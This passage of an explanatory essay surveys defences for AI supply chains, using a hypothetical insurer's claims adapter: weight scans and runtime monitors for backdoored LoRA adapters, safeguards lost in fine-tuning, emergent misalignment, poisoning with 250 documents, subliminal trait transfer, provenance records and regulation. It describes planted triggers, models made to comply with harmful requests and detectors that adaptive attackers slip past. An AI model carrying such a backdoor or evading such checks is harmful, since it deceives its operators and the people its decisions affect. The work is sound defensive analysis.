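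The planted response also seems to have been conspicuous. In the Llama adapters with the most poisoned data, words like "HACKED" typically ranked about fifth among the words favoured by the strongest pattern in one matrix. At the lowest poisoning rate, they hardly ever ranked in the top 20, yet the detector still caught the adapters, so detection didn't depend on those words alone. But a backdoor that makes the insurer's adapter answer "pay" might look much more like ordinary training.

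The signature of a backdoor also differs between base models. The most useful kind of statistic was the strongest pattern's share for Qwen, kurtosis for Llama and entropy for Gemma. A buyer with a different base model would need a new set of labelled adapters, which in this design means making 500, including 100 with backdoors. A hub or a security company could do that for popular base models, but an insurer almost certainly wouldn't.

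### A simpler statistic that stopped working

In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) tried an even simpler approach on adapters for detecting prompts that try to hijack a model. An adapter for Qwen 2.5 1.5B changed 196 matrices. Lelle measured the typical size of an entry in BA for each matrix, then calculated how much that size varied across all 196. It varied more in every backdoored adapter than in any clean one.

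The same measurement failed on a bigger model from the same family. These are the AUCs (0.5 is guessing):

| Base model | Clean and backdoored adapters | Variation in size | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 4 and 30 | 1.000 | 0.983 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4 and 19 | 0.645 | 0.684 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3 and 3 | 0.556 | 1.000 |

The random starting point of training explains most of the failure. On the small Qwen model, the backdoor shifted the statistic by about four times the usual spread among clean adapters. On the 7B model, the shift was only about a quarter of the spread, and the best single statistic caught 9 of the 19 backdoored adapters without a false alarm.

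The recovery on Llama is weaker evidence than it looks. With only three adapters of each kind, a useless statistic would separate them perfectly, in one direction or the other, 10% of the time. Lelle reports ten statistics for this model, and four separated the two kinds perfectly. That is more than luck would usually produce, but several of the statistics measure nearly the same thing. The clean groups are also very small throughout. Even if a test raises no false alarms on four clean adapters, its actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 53%.

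Even the adapter's rank affects which threshold works. The threshold for rank 16 caught no backdoored adapters at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. This is easy to fix because the adapter's configuration file lists its rank, but someone has to calibrate a threshold for each rank.

Lelle also found that statistics about the concentration of singular values did little better than guessing, with AUCs between 0.52 and 0.64. This is hard to reconcile with the idea behind the 20-number detector. The two studies may have examined different matrices, since Lelle's backdoors mostly changed those outside attention. Either way, researchers don't yet agree on what a backdoored adapter looks like.

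Running the adapters worked more consistently. Lelle put about 20 different phrases in front of the test inputs and checked whether any changed the answers unusually often. This caught all 30 backdoored adapters for the small Qwen model when some phrases resembled the trigger, and 25 or 26, depending on the statistic, when none did. With the original thresholds, the test also correctly classified all 11 adapters tried on the other two models. But a buyer doesn't know which phrases resemble the trigger, and one of the two behavioural statistics failed completely with a different trigger.

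### Stealthier backdoors and real malware

Of these studies, *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025) comes closest to a test with a determined attacker. It reports results for stealthy backdoors in four open-weight LoRA models. PEFTGuard, an earlier detector that classifies adapters from their weights, caught none of them. LLMScan, which examines the model's internal activity as it runs, caught 22% to 89%, depending on the model, and wrongly flagged 1% to 14% of clean adapters.

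PEFTGuard's failure shows that a detector based on weights can go from excellent to useless when the backdoors change, though it doesn't prove that the 20-number detector would fail too. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume an attacker who doesn't adapt to their detector, and describe its performance against one who does as an open problem.

Security companies have also started to offer checks. CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026) describes a two-stage approach for detecting backdoored LoRA models before deployment.

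Researchers built all these backdoors, so they don't show how often a buyer would meet one. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models, with 2,428 downloads in total. The main campaign hid ordinary Windows malware at the end of the model file and later tampered with the chat template. A detector that reads only the weights would have missed both, so a buyer should check the rest of the download too. The scan didn't look for backdoors in weights, so it can't show that they are rare.

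### Watching for the trigger

An insurer that can't tell whether its adapter has a backdoor could still try to block the trigger. *LoRAScan* (Obidov, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that checks every prompt while the adapter is in use. The monitor needs the adapter's weights but no examples of backdoored adapters.

At each place where an adapter attaches to the base model, the matrix A reduces the model's internal activity to a few numbers per token. In a backdoored adapter, a trigger tends to produce a spike in those numbers. If M is the biggest reading for any token in the prompt and m is the average, LoRAScan calculates

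s = M ln(1 + M/m)

If all 50 tokens in a prompt give a reading of 2, s is about 1.4. If one of them gives 10 instead, s rises to about 17.

Before deployment, LoRAScan runs 40 ordinary prompts through the adapter and picks the 5% of attachment points with the steadiest readings. It then puts the scores at those points on a common scale, averages them, and rejects any prompt whose average is too high. In tests on 75 adapters for five models, LoRAScan rejected 98.49% of prompts with a trigger when it used only the steadiest points, compared with 81.24% when it used every attachment point.

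It also rejected 3.41% of clean prompts. If the scores had followed a bell curve, the threshold should have rejected only about 0.1%, so either the scores don't follow one or 40 general prompts are a poor guide to normal readings. The insurer could calibrate the monitor on its own claims instead. Even at 3.41%, the insurer would have to send only about 340 claims in 10,000 to an adjuster, which seems tolerable. The same rate would be a bigger problem for a public chatbot, which would annoy many users by refusing about one harmless question in 30.

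The backdoors came from a standard public benchmark, and Obidov and colleagues recognise that attackers might design new ones in response to the findings. The insurer also has to keep the adapter separate from the base model, because the signal is harder to detect once they are merged.

### Pulling the adapter back towards the base

The base model can also serve as a reference for repairing an adapter. In *LoRA-Patch*, Huo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) calculate a "refusal direction" for both the base model and the adapted model, which is the average difference between a model's internal activity on harmful prompts and on harmless ones. In their example, a clean adapter moved this direction moderately, while all five backdoored adapters moved it further. Their patch pushes the adapted model's internal activity back towards the base model's refusal direction whenever the model runs.

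Across three models, the patch lowered the average success rate of the backdoors from 74–78% to 39–50%. It also lowered accuracy on mathematics problems by about one to two percentage points. The patch worked better than the other repairs tested, but a backdoor that works 40% of the time is still a serious problem. The backdoors in these tests all made the model answer requests it should refuse. A backdoor that approves fraudulent claims may not affect refusals, in which case the patch would have little to correct.

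In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues had less success with a similar approach on 16 backdoored models. Pushing along a direction built from six general questions worked no better than pushing in random directions. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a buyer wouldn't know the trigger.

### When honest fine-tuning removes safeguards

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but further training for another purpose can undo part of that. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed this with Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* Fine-tuning on harmless, widely used datasets weakened the models' safeguards, though less than deliberately harmful data did. The maker of a fine-tune can therefore weaken a model's safeguards without doing anything that would look suspicious in a provenance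 record.

The damage can also spread well beyond the task. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave hostile or harmful answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code. The effect disappeared when the users in the training data asked for insecure code for a security class. So the model apparently learned something broader than how to write insecure code, and a test of its coding alone wouldn't have found it.

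Obidov and colleagues provide a more recent measurement. They took models with backdoors that switch off refusals and fine-tuned them on clean data to see whether that would remove the backdoor. This is how often the models complied with harmful requests:

| Model | Without trigger, before | Without trigger, after | With trigger, before | With trigger, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2.6% | 51.9% | 86.5% | 51.9% |
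| OpenChat 3.5 | 4.0% | 38.4% | 86.5% | 40.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 3.0% | 37.6% | 86.9% | 41.4% |
| Vicuna 13B | 12.1% | 2.0% | 87.9% | 2.2% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 24.7% | 8.5% | 85.9% | 10.1% |

After the treatment, Llama 3 answered about half of all harmful requests, with or without the trigger. Someone who measured only the triggered requests would have seen the share answered fall from 86.5% to 51.9% and concluded that the treatment had partly worked.

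Vicuna and DeepSeek became safer, so the direction of the change is hard to predict. These models also already had backdoors, and an ordinary fine-tune may lose less safety. The effect on the backdoor also varies between studies. When Huo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 on clean data, the average success rate of their backdoors went from 77% to 78%. The two groups presumably used different data or amounts of training.

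Some makers deliberately remove a model's tendency to refuse requests. Harabor and colleagues count over 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, the term for this removal. Buyers can tell from the name that these models have been altered, but a model that lost its refusals by accident has no such label, and its maker may not know about the loss.

### Testing the model that will actually run

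The insurer therefore can't rely on safety tests of the base model and has to run them again with the adapter attached. Aviation treats alterations in much the same way, because a part's approval covers the design that was approved, and a significant change to that design needs separate approval.

A small test can detect a large loss of safety. If the base model answers 2.6% of harmful requests and the adapted model answers 51.9%, sending 50 such requests to each would typically produce one harmful answer from the first and 26 from the second. But to have an 80% chance of detecting a smaller rise, from 2.6% to 5%, the insurer would need to send about 1,000 requests to each model.

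How much harm a weaker tendency to refuse does depends on the adapter's job. It may do little if the insurer's software accepts only "pay", "adjuster" or "fraud team" as an answer, but it could do a lot if the adapter also writes to customers.

### Combining adapters

The insurer may want to use two adapters at once, for example one that sorts claims and one that improves the model's French. Merging them gives

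W' = W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂

When two adapters are applied to the same model, their changes to the weights add up, but their effects on its behaviour may not. Suppose a unit in the network does nothing until its input exceeds 1, and each adapter raises that input from 0 to 0.6. Neither adapter activates the unit alone, but together they raise the input to 1.2, which activates it. Two adapters can therefore pass every test separately and still make the model misbehave when combined, even if both makers were honest.

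Scanning each adapter separately can't rule this out. Scanning the merged version is also difficult, because two rank-16 adapters can combine into a change of rank 32, and a threshold set for rank 16 may be wrong for it. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since ten adapters can form 1,013 combinations of two or more. The insurer should first choose the combination it wants, then test that one.

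## Can a dataset be accepted on inspection?

Unlike a set of weights, a dataset can be read, so inspection finds copies, garbled entries and openly harmful text. But it can easily miss a few hundred poisoned documents in a huge collection, and some data can give a model an unwanted trait without containing anything that looks wrong.

Suppose the insurer decides to train its own claims adapter. It gets 20,000 old claims from another company, each labelled with the team that should handle it.

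### Four kinds of inspection

Deduplication finds exact copies by comparing hashes. It finds near-copies by splitting each example into short runs of words and calculating what share of all the different runs in two examples appear in both. If two claims have 100 different runs each and share 80, they have 120 different runs in total, so their similarity is 80/120, or 67%. The insurer should also compare the dataset with its own test claims, because any overlap would inflate the adapter's score. Deduplication may catch an attacker who pasted in the same text many times, but not one who varied the wording.

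A content classifier scores every example for problems such as abuse or personal data. It can screen a whole dataset quickly but is only reliable for the kinds of harm its makers had in mind. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that harmful training data can pass such screening.

Outlier detection turns each example into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, then flags the examples whose numbers are far from the rest. It would find a recipe among the claims. It would also flag rare but honest claims, which may be the most useful for training the adapter, and it would miss a poisoned claim that looked typical.

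In trial training, the insurer trains a model on the data and tests the result. This is the only one of the four that measures what a model learns from the data, but it works only if the insurer tests for the right thing. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes training models on sets of 6,000 examples with different proportions of bad data. The models began to misbehave more broadly when somewhere between 25% and 75% of the examples were bad. A pattern in their internal activity associated with this misbehaviour appeared when only 5% were bad, while the behaviour tests still measured 0% misbehaviour. So it may be worth examining the trial model's internal activity as well as its answers, if somebody has already worked out which pattern to look for.

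The insurer should run the trial on the exact mixture it plans to use, because Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data does not necessarily dilute poison and can even strengthen it.

### How few poisoned documents are enough

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data. Under that assumption, big models would be hard to poison because they train on so much text. The team came from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities.

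The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half of the models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio. The others, all from the two smallest sizes, trained on half or twice that ratio. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set. These documents taught the model to produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a trigger phrase.

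The backdoor didn't work with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it worked at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. An attack counted as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50, and the increase exceeded 200 in every model with 250 or 500 poisoned documents.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them come to 420,000 tokens. The 13-billion-parameter models trained on 260 billion. The poisoned share is

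420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016

or 0.00016%.

If the clean documents average 1,000 tokens, there are about 260 million of them, and roughly one document in a million is poisoned. An inspector who reads 10,000 documents at random has about a 1% chance of seeing a poisoned one. To have a 95% chance, the inspector would need to read 3.1 million documents, which would take about 26 years of full-time work at a minute each.

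A classifier could check every document, but it would need a very low false-positive rate. If it caught all 250 poisoned documents and wrongly flagged one clean document in a thousand, it would produce about 260,000 false alarms.

Trial training on a sample can fail to reveal a backdoor. A random tenth of the corpus would contain about 25 of the 250 poisoned documents, and even 100 were too few to plant the backdoor. The trial model would probably pass, even though a model trained on the full corpus would have the backdoor.

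### What the poisoning study leaves open

Gibberish is a mild fault, and Souly and colleagues chose it partly because they could measure it without further training. They don't know whether more complicated behaviour would take more documents. They also didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the training that turns a raw model into a chat assistant. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The largest model they trained is small by current standards.

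The fine-tuning experiments tested a more serious attack, in which the trigger made Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

The insurer's dataset is much easier to sample than a pretraining corpus. If 250 of its 20,000 claims are poisoned, a random sample of 300 will include at least one about 98% of the time. But whoever reads the sample still has to recognise it. Gibberish is obvious, but a fraudulent claim with an odd phrase in it and the label "pay" could pass for a clerical error.

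### Learning a preference from numbers

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect that no reader could be expected to spot. They found that one model can pass a trait to another through data that seems to have nothing to do with it, and called this subliminal learning. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the main experiment:

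1. Tell a model, the "teacher", that it loves a certain animal.
2. Ask it to continue thousands of sequences of random numbers.
3. Throw out any answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format, and keep 10,000 of the rest.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, the "student", on those numbers.
5. Ask the student to name its favourite animal.

A control student trains on numbers from the same model without the instruction about the animal.

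The researchers found the effect again in Qwen2.5 7B, and also when they used politicians instead of animals. The control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, while a student trained on numbers from a teacher that preferred Trump named him in about 78%.

They then trained a simple classifier to tell the two kinds of number sequence apart, and it had an AUC of 0.53, barely better than guessing. A tiny difference in each sequence might still be detectable across 10,000 of them, but a buyer would need clean numbers from the same teacher for comparison. Even then, the buyer would know only that the two sets differed, not what a student would learn from them. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) says that existing methods of prevention require knowing the trait in advance, and looks for a way around this.

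Models can pass on more than preferences in this way. Cloud and colleagues also studied teachers trained to misbehave. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that had learned to count letters wrote answers to unrelated instructions. A student built on the same model was trained on those answers, and its letter counting improved by 16.8 percentage points in one set-up and 32.5 in another.

### Why the origin matters

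When two datasets look the same but have different effects, a buyer needs to know where each came from. The most useful fact is which model wrote the data, because the effect is much stronger when that model (the teacher) and the model trained on the data (the student) share a base model. Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical reason for this. If the two start from the same weights, under certain conditions, training the student to imitate the teacher on any task moves it towards the teacher in general.

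Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested how much the teacher and student models need to have in common. They used two families of small models, Pythia and OLMo, and counted a run as a success if the student favoured the teacher's animal more than any control student did.

| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median gain in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
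| The same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia models with the same starting weights but a different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia models that differ in both | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer doesn't strictly require a shared base, but it is usually far weaker without one. One exception was a gain of 61.1 points, the largest between Pythia models that differed in both respects.

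Studies of bigger models also mostly find little or no transfer between model families. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained two student models on the same million number sequences from a Qwen model with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings, and the Llama student did so in a few percent. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer in either direction between Qwen and OLMo for three animals. In *Beyond Owls*, a student from a different family than its teacher learned nothing about counting letters.

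These results are only partly reassuring for an insurer, because claims are written in ordinary text. Several of these papers cite work by Draganov and colleagues, who found that traits can pass between model families through such text. If a model wrote the 20,000 claims, choosing a student from a different family would lower the risk but wouldn't remove it.

Knowing the teacher's name isn't enough, either. In the numbers experiment, the same weights produced both the biased and the control data, and only the teacher's instructions differed, so the label "generated by Qwen2.5 7B" would be true of both datasets.

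A useful record would have to say who or what chose a dataset's examples, as well as who wrote them. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a variant in which a biased model writes nothing and only selects examples from an existing dataset, so even a full list of authors could leave out the model's role.

### How fragile the effect is

Subliminal learning doesn't always happen. Van der Weijden and colleagues found almost no effect in a third model, Ministral 8B, and some students became less likely to name the teacher's animal. The effect was also weaker when the teacher wrote chess moves instead of numbers. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) tested paraphrases of ordinary text and found strong transfer for only two of five traits, in one small model.

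Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) go further in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, arguing that the effect comes from LoRA. In their experiments, it was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning. But Tang and colleagues found transfer with full fine-tuning in a much smaller model, so the title seems too strong. Even if it were correct, it would not reassure the insurer, which is training a LoRA adapter.

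Nief and colleagues also found that the trait may appear only under certain conditions. One Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt (standing instructions) used in training, but in only 12.9% without one. Before training, the figure was 8.9%. A buyer who ran the trial model without that prompt could easily conclude that the data was harmless.

### Are the dataset's papers any good?

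If origin matters this much, a buyer needs reliable records of it, but few datasets have them. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers and legal experts, has checked the documentation of popular datasets by tracing each one back to its sources.

*The Data Provenance Initiative* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2023) audited 1,858 text datasets used for fine-tuning. More than 70% had no licence specified on the sites that hosted them. Of the licences analysed on Hugging Face, 66% were in a different category of permitted use from the one the dataset's author had chosen, often a more permissive one. By searching papers and code repositories, the auditors reduced the share with no specified licence to 30%. Much of the missing information therefore existed but had been lost as people repackaged the data.

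A later audit, *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024), covered nearly 4,000 datasets and found that dataset licences were inconsistent with the restrictions on their sources for over 55% of the content. In text datasets, the restrictions often came from the terms of the AI model that had generated the data. The model most often listed, for 15% of the model-generated datasets, was ChatGPT with no version given, which would be close to useless to a buyer worried about subliminal learning.

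Things don't seem to have improved much. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) examined datasets labelled with one of three common permissive licences and found that 96.5% lacked the required licence text. Only 27.59% of the models trained on properly documented datasets kept the dataset's copyright notice. Less popular datasets may be worse, because these audits can only follow declared links. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) found that just 7.1% of models on Hugging Face declare their training data.

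A wrong licence can get the insurer sued, but it doesn't affect what the adapter learns. It is still a bad sign for the rest of the record. A licence is one short entry that anyone can copy from the original page, and if people get that wrong so often, they are unlikely to have kept the teacher's instructions.

### Signed records and proofs

A signature would at least stop people from changing a dataset's record without anyone noticing. Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025), in *ZKPROV*, combine signed records with zero-knowledge proofs, for cases such as hospitals where the data has to stay private. An authority, such as the hospital, signs a record containing a fingerprint of the dataset and a description of it. A company fine-tunes a model on the data and sends a proof with each answer it gives. The proof shows that:

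- the authority signed the dataset's record
- the company has correctly subtracted the base model's weights from the fine-tuned ones
- it has combined that difference with numbers derived from the signed record
- the proof belongs to this question and this answer.

None of this proves that the company trained on the dataset, because a company that held a signed record but trained on other data could still do all of these calculations correctly. Namazi and colleagues claim that a valid proof ties the model to the data, but their formal definition of a forgery covers only proofs that use a record the authority never signed. Akgül and colleagues' system for fine-tuning avoids this gap by proving every training step, which takes much more computation.

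ZKPROV's speed is also unclear. One table lists about 1.5 seconds to produce a proof for a model with 32 layers, while another lists 122 seconds for a proof, with no explanation of the difference. The design also assumes that the authority signs only genuine datasets. Like the proof from Akgül and colleagues, ZKPROV can't show that the data is good.

### When the data changes after listing

For some very large datasets, the maker publishes only a list of web addresses, and each buyer downloads the pages. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) points out that the list can stay fixed while the pages change. Anyone who takes over a listed address can alter what later buyers receive. Two buyers could therefore verify the signature on the same list and still download different data.

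Datasets built from publicly editable pages have a similar weakness. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia, which would amount to about 0.27% of one typical training set. That is roughly 1,700 times the share of 250 documents in the largest models' training data.

The maker can guard against later changes by publishing a hash of each page along with its address, so that buyers can discard any page that no longer matches. Buyers would also lose many harmless pages, such as those where someone had corrected a typo. Distributing a stored copy of every page avoids that loss, but the files may be enormous and the maker may not have the right to share them.

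## Which evidence should a buyer rely on for which fault?

A buyer can use provenance to estimate roughly how likely tampering is before running any test. A test result then raises or lowers that estimate, and how much depends heavily on whether the attacker knew about the test.

### Updating on a test result

Let π be the chance, judged from provenance alone, that someone has tampered with a component. Statisticians call this the prior. A detector flags a share d of the tampered components and, by mistake, a share f of the clean ones. Bayes' rule gives the chance of tampering after a pass:

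P(tampered | pass) = π(1 − d) / (π(1 − d) + (1 − π)(1 − f))

Suppose, for illustration, that the insurer's adapter has a 1 in 1,000 prior chance of being bad, and that a detector catches 95% of bad adapters and wrongly flags 2% of clean ones. A million such adapters would include 1,000 bad ones. The detector would miss 50 of those and pass 979,020 clean ones, so an adapter that passes has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of being bad.

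If the attackers know the detector, it may catch only 20% of their adapters, missing 800 instead of 50. A pass would then lower the chance that an adapter came from an attacker only slightly, from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,200.

As with the TrojAI scanners, a flag is weak evidence when backdoors are rare. The 95% detector would flag 950 bad adapters and 19,980 clean ones, so a flagged adapter has only about a 5% chance of being bad. If a second detector with the same error rates also flagged it, the chance would rise to 69%, but only if the two detectors' errors were unrelated. Using detectors built by different people probably helps. Reese and colleagues report that combining detectors from several TrojAI teams worked better than combining detectors from one team.

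The insurer won't know which kind of attacker it faces. If half of all bad adapters come from adaptive attackers, an adapter that passes the detector still has about a 1 in 2,300 chance of being bad, and adaptive attackers account for 94% of that risk. Running the same detector again would not catch their adapters.

The prior matters just as much as the detector:

| Prior chance of tampering | After a pass, if the detector catches 95% | After a pass, if it catches 20% |
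|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 120 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 1,200 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 196,000 | 1 in 12,000 |

An untested adapter with a 1 in 10,000 prior probability of a fault is a safer choice than one with a prior of 1 in 100 that has passed the good detector.

Nobody knows the real priors. *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026), an essay from the security vendor Semgrep, says there is no public evidence that anyone has deliberately poisoned a widely used open model. That is mildly reassuring, but few people have looked, and the available detectors miss some poisoned models. The insurer should try several priors and see whether its decision changes.

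A trusted company's signature is a good reason to lower the prior, but after the TanStack attack the insurer shouldn't lower it to zero.

The same formula shows that testing works much better for honest defects. Suppose one in three claims adapters handles flood claims badly, and a test on the insurer's own flood claims catches 99% of the defective adapters and wrongly fails 2% of the sound ones. A pass lowers the chance of the defect from 1 in 3 to about 1 in 200, and a failure raises it to 96%. Both results are informative because honest defects are common and nobody has concealed them.

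### Parts without a nuclear pedigree

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) expects safety-related parts for nuclear power plants to come from makers with a special nuclear quality programme. A plant can instead buy an ordinary commercial part and put it through "commercial-grade dedication". eCFR's *§ 21.3 Definitions*, the current text of the rule, requires this process to provide reasonable assurance that the part will perform its safety function. The part then counts as equivalent to one made under a nuclear quality programme.

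The process starts with what the part has to do and how it could fail. From this, engineers choose its critical characteristics, which are the design, material and performance characteristics that matter for its safety function. Somebody then has to verify each of them. NRC's *Inspection of Commercial-Grade Dedication Programs*, a manual for the agency's inspectors, describes four methods:

1. Test or inspect the part after delivery.
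2. Survey the supplier, to check that it really controls the characteristic in question.
3. Go to the supplier's premises and watch the work (source verification).
4. Use the documented performance record of the part or its supplier.

EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, set out the same four methods in a guideline after its committee visited plants and suppliers. Its guidance on dedicating digital equipment also recommends testing, analysis, vendor assessment and a careful review of operating experience.

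A buyer can't rely on a performance record alone, or on a survey alone if the supplier's quality controls are undocumented. Checking the part number and certificate on arrival isn't enough either. If the buyer goes through a distributor, a survey has to cover the manufacturer as well. A model hub acts as the distributor, so its security checks provide little evidence of how the maker trained the weights.

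The most useful rule is the NRC's requirement that a buyer trace an item to its manufacturer when it relies on the manufacturer to verify a critical characteristic. A buyer that measures the characteristic itself doesn't need the manufacturer's word for it. This rule seems sensible for AI components too. The insurer can test an unknown maker's adapter for accuracy and ignore the maker's claims about accuracy, but it needs to know who made any claim it can't check.

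The plant, the manufacturer or an outside company can carry out the dedication. Whoever does so must work under the nuclear quality rules, keep records that others can audit, and report defects. In effect, the NRC requires a pedigree from whoever checks the part instead of from its maker.

### Dedicating the insurer's adapter

The insurer could use much the same procedure. Its adapter has to sort claims correctly, so accuracy is a critical characteristic, which the insurer can verify with a test on 1,000 of its own claims. The adapter also has to work with a particular base model, template and precision, and the insurer can verify this by testing the complete system. It can then compare hashes to check that the file it runs is the one it tested.

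The absence of a backdoor is the hard characteristic to verify. Under the nuclear rule, a buyer can't dedicate a part that needs inspection during manufacture because one or more of its critical characteristics can't otherwise be verified. Nobody can reliably verify that a finished adapter has no backdoor, so by this standard the insurer couldn't dedicate a stranger's adapter.

There are two ways around this. One is for the insurer to train the adapter itself, if the maker shares the data and training code. This is affordable because adapters are small. The weights will differ slightly from the maker's, but that doesn't matter if the insurer uses its own copy. The maker then can't tamper with the weights directly, but the data could still be poisoned, and the insurer has to read the code before running it.

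The other way is to change the adapter's job. The NRC's manual bases a part's critical characteristics on what the part is for, so a part with a less dangerous job has fewer of them. The insurer could let the adapter approve only claims under £500, after ordinary software has confirmed that the policy is valid, and send the rest to a person. The insurer could also limit each customer to one automatic payment a year. A backdoor might still work, but no customer could use it to steal £500 or more in a year.

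This second option is probably the best protection against an adaptive attacker, because it doesn't depend on detecting anything. It takes up some of the adjusters' time, and it wouldn't suit an adapter whose whole purpose is to approve large claims.

The NRC's manual treats a replacement part as identical only if its design, materials and manufacturing process are unchanged. Meeting the same industry standard isn't enough. A new version of the adapter has new weights, so the insurer has to verify the critical characteristics again, even if the maker reports the same benchmark score.

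### Matching the evidence to the fault

| Fault | Best evidence | What else helps | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor results on ordinary claims | A test on the insurer's own claims | A record of the training data, which may suggest weak spots | The maker's public benchmark score |
| A rare but serious error | A large test on that type of claim | Human review of those claims | A high overall score |
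| A changed or corrupted download | A hash or signature from a source the insurer trusts | A second copy from the maker | A performance test |
| A false name or undisclosed base model | A lineage test against the claimed base | Confirmation from the makers of both models | The "base model" field on the model card |
| A hosted service that substitutes a cheaper model | A statistical comparison with the reference weights | Repeating the test at random times | One good answer |
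| A backdoor from a careless attacker | A weight scan or trigger inversion | The maker's identity and record | Ordinary accuracy tests |
| A backdoor from an adaptive attacker | Training by the insurer or a party it trusts | Limits on what the model can do | A pass from a scanner the attacker knows |
| Safeguards lost in fine-tuning | Safety tests on the combined model | The same tests on the base, for comparison | The base model's published safety results |
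| A trait hidden in generated data | A record of which model wrote the data and with what instructions | Trial training on the exact mixture | Reading a sample |
| A forbidden origin or the wrong licence | Records traced back to the original source | A lineage test | Any test of how well the model works |

Even the best evidence available for a fault can be weak. A trusted party can still train on poisoned data, and there is rarely a record of the teacher model's instructions. The insurer may have to accept the risk of some of these faults or limit the damage they can do.

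### What the rules ask for

In January 2026, the White House budget office stopped requiring one kind of provenance evidence for software. Under a 2022 policy, federal agencies had to get a signed form from each software producer declaring that it followed NIST's guidance on secure development. Memorandum M-26-05 withdrew this requirement. In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, Vought (2026) called the old process "unproven and burdensome" and complained that it put compliance ahead of real investment in security.

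The form was much weaker than the build attestations SLSA describes. It was the producer's own statement about its general practices and wasn't tied to the hash of any particular file. A producer could sign it honestly and still ship a bad release, so Vought had a point.

But the memorandum doesn't replace the form with a required test. Each agency must keep an inventory of its software and hardware and choose checks that match its own risks. Agencies may still ask for the form or a software bill of materials. Inside Government Contracts, a law firm's blog, said it was uncertain how quickly agencies would develop their own processes. The new policy may well lead to better checks at agencies with good engineers, but other agencies may just do less checking.

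The EU's AI Act requires both kinds of evidence. Since 2 August 2025, anyone placing a new general-purpose model on the EU market, including an open-weight model, has had to publish a summary of its training data. The European Commission has been able to enforce this since 2 August 2026. Models that were on the market before the duty began have until 2 August 2027. The summary is coarse provenance evidence, and an accurate one could still leave out 250 poisoned documents.

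People who modify a model can acquire duties of their own. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, the modifier generally counts as the provider of a new general-purpose model if the modification used more than a third of the computing used for the original. An insurer's adapter would use far less. Cursor's Composer 2 apparently would exceed the threshold, since Cursor said about three-quarters of the computing behind the model came after the Kimi base.

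For high-risk systems, the Act requires a component's supplier to agree in writing what information and technical access it will give the system's maker. Free and open-source components are exempt, unless they are general-purpose models. The system's maker also has to show that the system is accurate and robust, which takes testing. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for the uses the Act lists. The list includes pricing life and health insurance but doesn't mention sorting claims, so the duties may not apply to the insurer in this example.

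### Excluding models by origin

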